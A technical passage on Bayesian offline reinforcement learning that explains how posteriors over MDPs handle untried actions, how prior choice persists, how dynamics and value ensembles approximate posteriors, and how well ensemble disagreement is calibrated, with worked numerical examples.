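The behaviour policy drops out of the posterior over MDPs if there are no hidden confounders and the prior treats the behaviour policy and the environment as independent. The prior then splits into $P(M)\,P(\pi_\beta)$, and the terms with $\pi_\beta$ form a separate factor, which becomes a constant when the analyst sums over all possible behaviour policies. *Posterior Predictive Propensity Scores and p-Values* (2022) derives the same result for medical treatments and credits it to Rubin (1978). Li, Ding and Mealli (2022) say in *Bayesian Causal Inference* that analysts adopt the independence condition mainly because it simplifies modelling and computation.

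*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) uses the resulting shorter formula, in which the likelihood includes only terms for rewards and next states. The formula applies even if several decision-makers produced the log or their choices depended on earlier steps.

### The posterior in a small MDP

With few states and actions, the analyst can calculate the posterior by adding counts. The usual prior for the probability $p$ of an event, such as arriving on time, is the Beta distribution. $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$ has a density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$ and a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. $\text{Beta}(1,1)$ is uniform, so every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

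On the main road, 60 of the 100 trips were on time. Multiplying the uniform prior by the likelihood $p^{60}(1-p)^{40}$ gives $\text{Beta}(61, 41)$, with a mean of 0.598 and a standard deviation of 0.048. The mean is slightly below 0.6 because the prior has the same effect as one extra on-time trip and one extra late one. The log has no trips on the side street, so its posterior is the same as its prior, $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289.

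The Dirichlet distribution extends this to more than two outcomes, such as the possible next states. In the four-state example, suppose that taking $b$ in state 1 led to state 2 in 9 of the 12 records and to state 3 in the other 3. A $\text{Dirichlet}(1,1,1,1)$ prior becomes $\text{Dirichlet}(1,10,4,1)$, and the expected transition probabilities are 0.06, 0.63, 0.25 and 0.06. For $b$ in state 4, the expected probabilities are still 0.25 each.

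This prior works badly when there are many states. Suppose an MDP has 1,000 states, and an action led to the same next state all 12 times it was tried in one state. With a Dirichlet prior whose parameters are all 1, the posterior gives that next state a probability of $13/1012$, or 1.3 per cent, and spreads the rest over 999 states that never followed the action. Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, point out this problem and describe a common remedy, which is to make each parameter inversely proportional to the number of outcomes. With parameters of 0.001, the observed next state gets a probability of 92 per cent.

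The same prior also implies a strong assumption about untried actions. Suppose the values of the 1,000 states have a standard deviation of 3. With parameters of 1, the expected value of the state after an untried action has a standard deviation of only $3/\sqrt{1001} \approx 0.09$, because the prior spreads the transitions over so many states that good and bad ones average out. An analyst who chose this prior to express ignorance has therefore assumed, with high confidence, that every untried action leads to an average outcome. With parameters of 0.001, the standard deviation of the expected value is 2.1.

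### Why the prior persists on uncovered pairs

As the log grows, analysts with different priors come to agree about the main road but not about the side street. Suppose one analyst starts from $\text{Beta}(1,1)$ for both routes and another from $\text{Beta}(10,30)$, whose mean is 0.25. Their expected on-time rates for the main road differ by 0.25 at the start, by 0.10 after 100 trips, and by 0.001 after 10,000 trips if the share on time stays the same. For the side street, they differ by 0.25 throughout.

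This holds for any MDP if the covered and uncovered pairs are independent under the prior. Let $\phi$ stand for everything unknown about the covered pairs and the starting distribution, and $\lambda$ for everything unknown about the uncovered pairs.

1. Uncovered pairs contribute no factors to the likelihood, so $P(D \mid \phi, \lambda) = L(\phi)$.
2. Independence means that $P(\phi, \lambda) = P(\phi)\,P(\lambda)$.
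3. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\lambda \mid D) = \frac{P(\lambda)\int P(\phi)\,L(\phi)\,d\phi}{\int P(\lambda')\,d\lambda' \int P(\phi)\,L(\phi)\,d\phi} = P(\lambda).$$

The integral over $\phi$ cancels, and the prior over $\lambda'$ integrates to 1. The result is exact for a log of any length, so it also holds in the limit of infinite data.

Statisticians call such a model partially identified, meaning that unlimited data would determine some of its unknowns but not all. In *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, Poirier (1998) observes that a Bayesian can always analyse such a model with a proper prior (one that integrates to 1), but that the posterior for some quantities will be identical to the prior.

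Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, gives an example from an HIV survey with 787 blood samples, of which 52 tested positive, 699 tested negative and 36 had no result. A uniform prior on the share of positives among the missing results stays uniform whatever the data. Even if a much larger survey had the same proportions, the infection rate could be anywhere from 6.6 per cent, if none of the missing results were positive, to 11.2 per cent, if all were.

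Without independence, the log can change beliefs about uncovered pairs, but only indirectly. Gustafson's general rule is that $P(\lambda \mid \phi, D) = P(\lambda \mid \phi)$. The data show what $\phi$ is, and the prior alone determines what that implies about $\lambda$. As the log grows, the posterior on $\lambda$ approaches $P(\lambda \mid \phi^*)$, where $\phi^*$ is the true value of $\phi$. The identified set is the range of values that unlimited data would leave possible. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) similarly concludes that the posterior eventually concentrates around this set, but that its shape inside the set can depend on the prior even in the limit.

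Bayesian intervals can therefore look more precise than the data justify. Any on-time rate from 0 to 1 for the side street is consistent with the log, but the central 90 per cent interval of $\text{Beta}(1,1)$ runs only from 0.05 to 0.95. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) proves more generally that, in large samples, the narrowest Bayesian regions exclude part of the estimated identified set, whereas frequentist confidence sets extend beyond it.

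An analyst can avoid some of this dependence by putting a prior only on what the data can identify. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) does this for models of people's choices and reports a posterior for the identified set. In the two-route example, the analyst would report $\text{Beta}(61,41)$ for the main road and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the side street. This report describes the logged data accurately, but the analyst would also need a prior on the side street to calculate an average return for a policy that uses it.

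### When the logger's choices are evidence

A local driver may have a good reason never to take the side street, just as physicians avoid a drug they know to be harmful. If so, the driver's choice is evidence about the street.

Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Imitation and Online Reinforcement Learning*, build this into the likelihood. They model an expert who picks better actions more often:

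$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s, M) = \frac{\exp\big(\kappa\, Q^*_M(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\kappa\, Q^*_M(s,a')\big)},$$

where $Q^*_M$ is the optimal value function in $M$ and $\kappa$ is the expert's competence. At $\kappa = 0$ the expert chooses at random and the choices carry no information. As $\kappa$ grows, the expert approaches the optimal policy. The formula now depends on $M$, so it stays in the posterior.

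Suppose the driver has $\kappa = 10$ and the main road's on-time rate is known to be 0.6. If the side street's rate were 0.3, the driver would pick the main road 95 per cent of the time, but the chance of picking it 100 times in a row would be less than 1 per cent. If the side street's rate were 0.1, that chance would be about 51 per cent. With a uniform prior over the side street's rate, seeing 100 main-road trips in a row lowers the mean estimate of that rate from 0.5 to about 0.09, even though the log contains no side-street trips.

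This calculation treats the log as 100 separate decisions. If the driver compared the routes once and then kept to the main road out of habit, the log contains only one decision, and the posterior mean is about 0.32. If the driver knew nothing about the side street, the posterior mean stays at 0.5. The log is the same in all three cases, so the analyst has to find out about the driver to choose between them.

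Hao and colleagues prove that if the expert is competent enough and the agent models the expert, the reward the agent loses during later online learning falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations. In their experiments, an approximate version of this agent did substantially better than one that used the same demonstrations without modelling the expert. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Informed Posterior Sampling*, extend the approach to tasks with no fixed end. In both papers, the agent keeps learning after it receives the log, so it has a chance to correct a wrong model of the expert.

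*Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses an expert's choices to narrow the posterior over unknown transitions, fully offline and with known rewards. It starts from the Dirichlet posterior and keeps only the transition probabilities that would make the expert nearly optimal. In each state, every action the expert took must be better by at least $\varepsilon$ than every action the expert didn't take, and the actions taken must be within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Nearly all draws from the ordinary posterior would break these rules, so instead of drawing from it and discarding the failures, the paper uses a sampler that bounces off the boundaries of the permitted region. It reports better decisions than standard methods in artificial environments and on intensive-care data for patients with low blood pressure.

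With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a main-road rate of 0.6, the rule would limit the side street to rates below 0.55, with a mean of 0.275 under a uniform prior. This is risky if the driver was cautious or ill-informed, because the posterior gives zero probability to every MDP in which the side street is better, and no later evidence can raise a probability from zero. The rule can also go wrong with a good expert when the log is short. If the expert visits a state once and picks one of two equally good actions, the rule treats the other as inferior.

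Assuming that the behaviour policy carries no information can also be a stronger claim than it looks. *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) studies selection bias, the gap between the average outcome of people who received a treatment and the average if everyone had received it. In the paper's linear example, many recorded variables influence both the treatment and the outcome, with independent random weights for each. These influences nearly cancel out, so the prior already implies that selection bias is close to zero. Going from 100 variables to 10,000 makes the prior on the bias ten times narrower, although measuring more things about a person is no reason to expect less bias.

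Linero shows that the data may not correct this if the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of records. In a hospital log with thousands of measurements per patient, this problem can affect even treatments that appear often. Linero recommends adding an estimate of the treatment probability to the outcome model.

### Choosing a prior

Independent priors make the fewest assumptions about how pairs relate, but an agent that uses them learns nothing about $b$ in state 4 from records of any other pair. The alternatives let records of one pair change the agent's beliefs about another.

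Smooth priors assume that similar states behave similarly. Li and colleagues compare three priors on simulated data from 250 treated and 250 untreated patients. The two groups overlap in the middle of the range of a single measured variable but hardly at all towards the ends, and the treatment effect is 5 for everyone. All three models give similar answers where the groups overlap. Towards the ends, a linear model's intervals stay narrow, and a model made of many decision trees gives intervals about as wide as in the middle. A Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby points have similar outcomes and distant ones are nearly unrelated, gives wider intervals as the overlap shrinks.

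The linear model's low uncertainty does no harm here because the true relationship in this simulation is linear. Its uncertainty would have been just as low if the relationship had changed where the groups stop overlapping. A Gaussian process is the better default for a log with gaps because its predictions return to the prior far from the data, although the analyst still has to decide how quickly they do so with distance.

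A correlated prior can also give a probability to the assumption that $b$ has the same effect in every state. Suppose that in the four-state example, 9 of the 12 records of $b$ in state 1 have a reward of 1 and the other 3 have a reward of 0. In state 4, the two actions lead to the same next states, and $a$ earns 0.6 on average. The analyst gives probability $w$ to the hypothesis that $b$ has the same reward rate in states 1 and 4, and probability $1 - w$ to the hypothesis that the two rates are unrelated, with uniform priors on the rates.

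The posterior for $b$ in state 1 is $\text{Beta}(10,4)$, with a mean of 0.714. In state 4, it is a mixture of $\text{Beta}(10,4)$ and $\text{Beta}(1,1)$:

| $w$ | Expected reward of $b$ in state 4 | Standard deviation | Better action in state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | $a$ |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.27 | $a$ |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.24 | $b$ |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.12 | $b$ |

If $b$ works the same way everywhere, an analyst with $w = 1$ gains about 0.1 per visit to state 4 by using 12 records from another state. If $b$ earns 0.2 in state 4, the same analyst loses 0.4 per visit, and the small standard deviation makes the choice look safe. The log provides no basis for choosing $w$, because both hypotheses predict the same records in state 1. Having 12,000 records instead of 12 would make the posterior for state 1 very precise but leave $w$ unchanged.

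Records of $b$ in a second state would help. If 9 of 12 records in state 2 also earned a reward, the odds that $b$ has the same rate in states 1 and 2 would rise by a factor of about 2.4. If only 3 of 12 did, the odds would fall by a factor of about 8. Applying the result to state 4 would still require assuming that state 4 resembles states 1 and 2.

Gustafson describes such a mixture as a way to say that an assumption "perhaps" holds. In the HIV example, the assumption is that results go missing for reasons unrelated to infection. Giving it a weight of one half reduced the average error by 16 per cent when that weight was appropriate, and increased the error by 12 per cent when the assumption never held.

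The example also shows how a posterior weight can mislead. The survey raised the probability of this assumption from 0.5 to 0.79, even though nobody can test the assumption from the data. The increase is a side effect of the two priors, which predict different numbers of missing results. The prior without the assumption makes a missing share near one half most likely, and the actual share was under 5 per cent. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) analyses the general case, in which a link in the prior lets data affect beliefs about unidentified quantities.

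A physically structured prior goes further and makes every transition depend on a few shared constants. If an engineer models a robot arm by its masses and friction coefficients, for example, slow movements provide evidence about fast ones. Fellows and colleagues prove that for models with a fixed number of parameters, the expected loss from using the Bayesian policy instead of the optimal one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of records.

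Their proof assumes a smooth model that is identifiable, meaning that different parameter values produce different data. The two-route example with separate rates does not meet this condition. A physical model may meet it, but only if its equations still hold where the log has no records. If friction changes at speeds the arm never reached, the posterior can be narrow and wrong.

Ni, Jain and colleagues suggest taking the prior from a world foundation model, a large model pretrained to predict the behavior of many different environments. This could add real evidence, since the training data may include side streets in other cities even though the driver's log does not. The proposal does not yet have a worked-out method. The analyst would need to draw whole environments from the model, each behaving consistently throughout, and a model that predicts one next observation at a time does not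 directly provide them. The persistence result would still apply, so any error in the pretrained model would carry over to the posterior wherever the log has no records.

### Checking how much the prior matters

Since the log cannot settle the prior on uncovered pairs, an analyst should find out whether the choice of policy depends on it. Li and colleagues recommend keeping the identifiable and unidentifiable parameters separate and varying the unidentifiable ones over a plausible range. For an offline log, the check has four steps:

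1. List the uncovered and thinly covered pairs that the candidate policies would visit often.
2. Choose several priors for those pairs, including at least one under which the untried actions are good and one under which they are bad.
3. Recalculate the posterior and the expected return of each policy under each prior.
4. Find the point at which the best policy changes.

For the two routes, the check compares always taking the main road with always taking the side street over 20 trips:

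| Prior on both rates | Main road, expected on-time trips | Side street, expected on-time trips |
|---|---|---|
| $\text{Beta}(1,3)$ | 11.7 | 5 |
| $\text{Beta}(1,1)$ | 12.0 | 10 |
| $\text{Beta}(3,1)$ | 12.1 | 15 |

Changing the prior moves the main road's result by less than half a trip and the side street's by 10 trips. If the main road's posterior mean stays at 0.598, the best choice changes when the side street's expected rate passes that value. In the four-state example, the best choice changes at $w \approx 0.47$.

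The switching point is useful because an analyst who cannot choose between a $\text{Beta}(1,1)$ and a $\text{Beta}(2,3)$ prior may still be able to ask local drivers whether the side street is on time more than 60 per cent of the time. If informed people disagree, the data and the available knowledge do not support a firm choice between the two policies.

### Splitting the variance of the return

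A posterior also allows the analyst to measure how much of the uncertainty about a policy's return is epistemic and how much is aleatoric. Let $G$ be the return. The law of total variance gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid M]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M\big[\operatorname{Var}(G \mid M)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

The epistemic term measures how much the expected return differs between MDPs in the posterior. The aleatoric term is the variance due to luck within each MDP, averaged over the posterior. For 20 trips by a route with on-time rate $p$, the expected number of on-time trips is $20p$ and the variance due to luck is $20p(1-p)$. The epistemic term is therefore $400\operatorname{Var}(p)$ and the aleatoric term is $20\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$:

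| Route | Trips in the log | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 100 | 0.93 | 4.76 |
| Main road | 10,000 | 0.01 | 4.80 |
| Side street | 0 | 33.3 | 3.3 |

The split between epistemic and aleatoric variance depends on how many trips the policy will make. For $n$ trips by the side street, the epistemic variance is $n^2/12$ and the aleatoric variance is $n/6$. The aleatoric part is larger for one trip, the two are equal for two trips, and the epistemic part is ten times larger for 20 trips. The epistemic part grows faster because an unexpectedly bad route makes every trip worse.

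In larger MDPs the expected return is not a simple multiple of one rate, so Valdettaro and Faisal estimate the two terms by sampling. They draw many MDPs from the Dirichlet posterior. For each one, they calculate the policy's expected return exactly from the Bellman equation, and the variance of the return from similar linear equations due to Sobel (1982). The variance of the expected returns across the draws estimates the epistemic term, and the average of the return variances estimates the aleatoric term. The computation grows with the cube of the number of states, but for MDPs with fewer than 1,000 states and $\gamma = 0.999$ they found this more efficient than simulating long trajectories. They applied the method to records of sepsis treatment in intensive care.

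Valdettaro and Faisal say that the epistemic variance tends to zero with infinite data, but this is true only if the log eventually covers every pair that affects the policy's return. The epistemic variance for the side street stays at 33.3 no matter how many main-road trips the log contains.

Epistemic variance can also be low because of the prior, even when the log lacks the relevant data. Changing the side street's prior to $\text{Beta}(10,10)$ keeps the expected rate at 0.5 but reduces the epistemic variance from 33.3 to 4.8 with no new records. An analyst who reports the split should therefore also report the coverage of the relevant pairs.

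Fellows and colleagues apply the same distinction to learned models of continuous environments. They define the posterior information loss as the average KL divergence between the true environment and the models in the posterior, and prove that a policy's shortfall from the optimal return is small when this loss is small for every policy. For models with normally distributed errors of known size, the loss is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions across the posterior. They estimate this variance from the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same log.

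Fellows and colleagues use the sum of the squared error and the variance to choose a model's settings without online trials, and prefer settings for which the two parts are about equal. However, they estimate the squared error on logged data, whereas their guarantee depends on the error at the state-action pairs a policy would visit. On pairs the log doesn't cover, only the variance can indicate a problem. They expect the variance to rise there, but this requires a prior wide enough for the models to disagree where they have no data.

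## Approximate the posterior with learned models

Adding up counts gives an exact posterior only when states recur. For camera images or joint angles, the analyst usually models the environment with a neural network. The network's weights $\theta$ determine its predictions, so Bayes' rule applies to the weights:

$$P(\theta \mid D) = \frac{P(\theta)\prod_i p_\theta(r_i, s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)}{\int P(\theta')\prod_i p_{\theta'}(r_i, s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)\,d\theta'}.$$

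The numerator is easy to calculate for any one set of weights, but the denominator adds up the same quantity over every possible set. This integral has a simple formula for a small MDP with Beta and Dirichlet priors, but not for a neural network. The networks in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) have four layers of 200 neurons, or more than 120,000 weights each. Trying just two values per weight would mean checking more than $2^{120{,}000}$ networks. Sampling methods can avoid the integral, but they are slow because they have to move between distant sets of weights that fit the log about equally well. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models*, call exact inference generally intractable and use a handful of trained networks instead, as most recent work does.

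### Training a dynamics ensemble

A dynamics ensemble is a group of networks that each predict rewards and next states. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a network that takes a state and an action and outputs a normal distribution over the reward and next state, with mean $\mu_\theta(s,a)$ and its own spread. Many networks predict the change in state instead of the next state itself.
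2. Make $N$ copies with different random initial weights. Train each by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting its weights to maximise $\sum_i \log p_\theta(r_i, s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$.
3. Treat the trained networks as $N$ equally likely MDPs, so that each has a posterior probability of $1/N$.
4. Measure disagreement at a state-action pair as the standard deviation of the mean predictions, $U(s,a) = \operatorname{std}\big(\mu_{\theta_1}(s,a), \dots, \mu_{\theta_N}(s,a)\big)$.

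Each network's predicted spread estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between networks estimates the epistemic uncertainty. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the underlying assumption that models tend to agree where they have enough information and differ where they don't.

The two-route example shows how much this depends on the training. If each member is a table with one on-time rate per route and all members train on the same 100 trips, every member learns a rate of exactly 0.6 for the main road. Their disagreement is therefore zero, although the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.048. Training each member on its own 100 trips, drawn with replacement from the log, raises the disagreement to about 0.049, which is nearly right. Resampling still fails when there are very few records.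 If an action was tried three times and worked each time, every resample contains only successes, so the members agree perfectly, although the exact posterior from a uniform prior has a standard deviation of 0.16.

Training leaves each member's initial value for the side street unchanged, so the initial values act as the prior. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the disagreement is 0.289, the same as for a uniform prior. If every member starts at 0.5, the disagreement is zero. In a neural network, however, training on covered pairs shifts the predictions for uncovered ones, which makes this prior hard to inspect.

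### How many members an ensemble needs

A small ensemble can miss possibilities. If the members' rates for the side street are independent draws from a uniform prior, the chance that none exceeds 0.9 is 59 per cent with 5 members, 12 per cent with 20, and about 0.003 per cent with 100. A standard deviation calculated from a small ensemble is also unreliable. For normally distributed predictions, its typical error is about 35 per cent with 5 members and 7 per cent with 100.

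Ni, Derman and colleagues tested how ensemble size affects their Bayesian algorithm. Their main benchmark was D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated tasks. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100. The locomotion tasks involve robots that run or hop, Adroit involves a robotic hand, and AntMaze involves a four-legged robot in a maze. The averages for Adroit and AntMaze leave out tasks on which the algorithm scored about zero.

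| Benchmark | 100 members | 20 members | 5 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| NeoRL locomotion, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 60.3 | 59.8 |
| D4RL Adroit, 3 datasets | 42.2 | 30.0 | 32.6 |
| D4RL AntMaze, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 33.2 | 28.8 |

The largest ensemble, with 100 members, did best on all four benchmarks. This is good evidence that the common choice of 5 members is too few for this algorithm, although the comparison somewhat favours the largest ensemble because the smaller ones reused settings tuned for it. The algorithm also uses disagreement between ensemble members to decide when to cut off a rollout (a trajectory generated by a learned model), so some of the gain may come from better cut-offs rather than a more accurate posterior.

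On D4RL locomotion, Ni, Derman and colleagues gained 5.7 points by going from 5 to 20 ensemble members and another 8.5 by going from 20 to 100. They think 100 is close to the practical limit of what ensembling can offer on these tasks, but their scores don't establish this, since the second gain exceeded the first and they report no ensemble above 100 members.

### Ensembles of value functions

An alternative is to train several $Q$ functions on the log and measure how much their values differ. This needs no model of the dynamics, and the spread in an action's values can also reflect uncertainty about later steps. In the four-state example, suppose $a$ in state 3 always leads to state 4, where the policy chooses the untried action $b$. With 2,000 records of $a$ in state 3, the members of a dynamics ensemble make similar predictions for that action, but the $Q$ functions can still give it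 different values. If their values for $b$ in state 4 have a standard deviation of 2, their values for $a$ in state 3 have a standard deviation of $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$.

However, the 1.8 could come from an unknown reward, an unknown transition, or the learning process itself, since each network trains on targets built from its own changing estimates. An analyst deciding what data to collect would want to know which. A value ensemble also can't generate trajectories, and its values apply only to the policy it was evaluating.

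Many algorithms give every member the same training target, usually a deliberately low one such as

$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\operatorname{mean}_j\, Q_j(s', \pi(s')) - \operatorname{std}_j\, Q_j(s', \pi(s'))\Big).$$

With tables instead of networks, all members would then learn the same value for $a$ in state 3, and the disagreement there would fall from 1.8 to zero. With networks the result can be stranger. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, proved that for extremely wide networks the shared target can raise values when its purpose is to lower them. After many updates, the total penalty is

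$$(I + \gamma C + \gamma^2 C^2 + \dots)\,\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviations at the next state-action pairs and the matrix $C$ describes how training at one pair affects the prediction at another. Entries of $C$ can be negative. Suppose two pairs have standard deviations of 1 and 3, the only nonzero entry of $C$ is an effect of $-0.8$ from the second pair on the first, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The penalty at the first pair is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 3 = -0.2$, which is a bonus.

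If each member has its own target, the calculation combines that member's deviations first and takes the standard deviation across members last, so the penalty cannot be negative. In this example, the penalty is about 1.56 if the deviations are uncorrelated. Ghasemipour and colleagues also ran 1,000 small simulations with linear models. After they excluded unstable cases, the shared target produced a bonus in 221 simulations.

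They recommended training every member separately, and found that ensembles that save compute by sharing parts of a network between members did worse on difficult tasks. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) later found signs of a similar disadvantage in an ensemble of dynamics models for a robot.

### Reweighting the models

Weighting all ensemble members equally is crude. Two 2026 methods start from an ordinary dynamics ensemble and reweight its members using the critic, the current estimate of $Q$.

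Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, call their method PSPO. It trains 10 models by maximum likelihood and takes a batch of $b$ state-action pairs from the log or from rollouts. It then scores each model $M$ by how far its predictions are from satisfying the Bellman equation with the current critic:

$$F(M) = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\Big[Q(s_j,a_j) - r(s_j,a_j) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T_M}V(s')\Big]^2.$$

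A model's weight is proportional to $e^{-\beta F(M)}$, with $\beta = 1$ in the main experiments. Lin, Zhang and colleagues describe this as a generalised posterior. It differs greatly from an ordinary posterior because the score does not use the next states in the log. Suppose two models fit the log equally well and differ only on one uncovered pair, which makes up the whole batch. The critic values the pair at 10, and the two models imply values of 9.9 and 8. Bayes' rule with equal priors would keep the models equally likely, but PSPO gives the first about 54 times the weight of the second. If the critic's 10 was an overestimate, PSPO favours the model whose implied value is closer to that error.

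The reported weights also behave unlike a posterior, because they change during training while the log stays the same. On one log from a simulated walker, the effective number of models, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread, rises from 1.4 early in training to 3.4 late. Across nine logs it ranges from 1.3 to 7.5 out of 10, so at the low end the ensemble is little more than a single model.

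The main theorem proves that alternating between updating the weights, the critic and the policy converges to a unique solution, for finite MDPs and fixed models. It requires the models to be similar enough that

$$\Delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{\beta D\,\big(1+\gamma+\gamma Q_{\max}/\alpha\big)},$$

where $D$ bounds the error in the Bellman equation, $\Delta$ bounds the difference between two models' training targets, $Q_{\max}$ is the largest allowed value, and $\alpha$ is the strength of a term that keeps the policy near a reference policy. This is very hard to satisfy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between −1 and 1, and $\alpha = \beta = 1$, $Q_{\max}$ is at least 100 and $D$ is at least 198, so $\Delta$ must be below about $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The models would have to be practically identical. PSPO may well converge without meeting the condition, but the theorem gives little reason to expect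 it for an ensemble that disagrees.

In experiments, PSPO averages 91.2 on 18 D4RL locomotion datasets, against 88.2 for the best earlier method in the comparison. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Switching to equal weights lowered the score in every case tested, by 1.7 to 68.1 per cent.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) introduces PhyB, a method that deliberately weights models pessimistically. PhyB draws $N = 10$ models from a larger pool. For each state-action pair, it calculates the expected value $q_i$ of the next state under each model, keeps the $k = 5$ models with the lowest values, and weights them in proportion to $e^{-q_i/\lambda}$, with $\lambda = 0.33$. Suppose ten models put the side street's on-time rate at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95.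 Weighting them equally gives an average of 0.5, while applying PhyB's rule to these rates gives about 0.19.

One theorem bounds the error from replacing the full belief with this weighted subset. For an MDP with four states and two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards between −1 and 1, and equal weights on five models, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 137, which is too loose to be useful because any two returns differ by at most 20. Another theorem is meant to show that the estimated return does not exceed the true one, apart from error terms. It assumes that the true MDP is very probably in the ensemble, which Lin, Wang and Zheng justify partly by sufficient data coverage. That part of the justification does not hold for state-action pairs that the log does not cover.

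PhyB averages 91.0 on the same 18 datasets. Enlarging its ensemble with $k$ fixed at 5 lowers the score. On one hopping-robot log, going from 5 models to 12 reduced it from 119.9 to 112.6. This test also increases pessimism, because the five lowest of 12 predictions are more pessimistic than all five from the smaller ensemble. That may explain the apparent contradiction with the result of Ni, Derman and colleagues. On all three logs tested, PhyB did best when it kept every model.

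PSPO and PhyB draw a new model, or average over the models, at every step, which treats uncertainty about a fixed environment as new randomness at each step. If an agent draws the side street's rate once from a uniform prior and keeps it for 20 trips, the number of on-time arrivals has a variance of 36.7. If it redraws the rate for each trip, the variance falls to 5, and one late arrival doesn't help predict the next trip. Lin, Zhang and colleagues note that their objective matches the ordinary Bayesian one if the model stays fixed throughout an episode.

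The benchmark scores don't show which belief is more accurate. On the 12 datasets that all three papers use, the averages are about 84 for PSPO, 82 for PhyB and 80 for the equally weighted ensemble of Ni, Derman and colleagues. These methods make very different assumptions about untried actions, and they also train the policy differently. To judge a belief, we need to compare its uncertainty with its actual errors.

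### Ranking errors and sizing them

Disagreement can be useful in two separate ways: it can rank predictions by their error, and it can have the right scale, so that a disagreement of 0.1 means errors of about 0.1. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that ensemble variance followed the true prediction error most closely of the measures it compared. In November 2026, Singh tested ranking and scale on RWM-U, which simulates a four-legged robot with a learned ensemble of five members.

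Disagreement ranked the errors well, but its scale was poor. Over 100-step rollouts, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. If errors are normally distributed and the scale is right, about 68 per cent of them fall within one standard deviation. In the released model, only 4.6 per cent did at 100 steps, and 16 per cent at a single step.

Part of the problem at 100 steps is that the released code averages the five predictions at each step and feeds the average back to every member. The members therefore never follow their own predictions away from each other. Singh changed this, and also trained new ensembles with and without shared parts:

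| Ensemble | What each member receives | Test trajectories | Errors within one standard deviation at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | Average prediction | 20 | 4.6% |
| Released model | Its own prediction | 20 | 33% |
| Five new members with a shared core | Its own prediction | 20 | 42% |
| Three separate networks | Its own prediction | 20 | 48% |
| Five separate networks | Its own prediction | 4 | 60% |

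In the released model, 89 per cent of the parameters are identical across members, so only the other 11 per cent can make their predictions differ. Separate networks did better, but they also had 3.5 times as many parameters, and the best figure is based on only four trajectories. The evidence for separate networks is therefore only suggestive, though it agrees with what Ghasemipour and colleagues found for value functions.

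Singh also found that the members underestimate random noise. The released code trains each member by drawing a sample from its predicted distribution and minimising the sample's squared error. The expected loss is $(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the predicted mean and spread and $y$ is the observed outcome, so the loss is smallest when $\sigma$ is zero. On artificial data with known noise, the estimated spread was 22 times too small. Training by maximum likelihood, as in step 2 of the procedure, brought it to within about 2% of the true value.

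Multiplying the disagreement by a constant does not correct it in the released model, because the required factor grows with the length of the rollout, from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps. With a separate factor for each length, fitted on nine recorded episodes and tested on the tenth, close to 68 per cent of errors fell within one standard deviation, as in a normal distribution. At 100 steps, however, only 84 per cent fell within two standard deviations, compared with 95 per cent in a normal distribution, because very large errors were too common. On episodes that the newly trained models had never seen, the correction worked in only 72 of 180 checks.

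*UNIQ* (2026) rescales the disagreement in a value ensemble because its size depends on the task. It uses conformal calibration, which finds from held-out data how much to scale the uncertainty so that it covers a chosen share of errors. The guarantee applies to new data that resemble the held-out data, but an action missing from the log has no held-out errors to calibrate against.

Singh's results come from one robot, one gait and one dataset, and Singh trained no policy, so we don't know how much the wrong scale would harm one. It is less likely to harm a method that only compares disagreements, for example by stopping a rollout when disagreement is higher than almost anywhere in the log, than one that subtracts the raw disagreement from the reward.

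### When the members agree and are wrong

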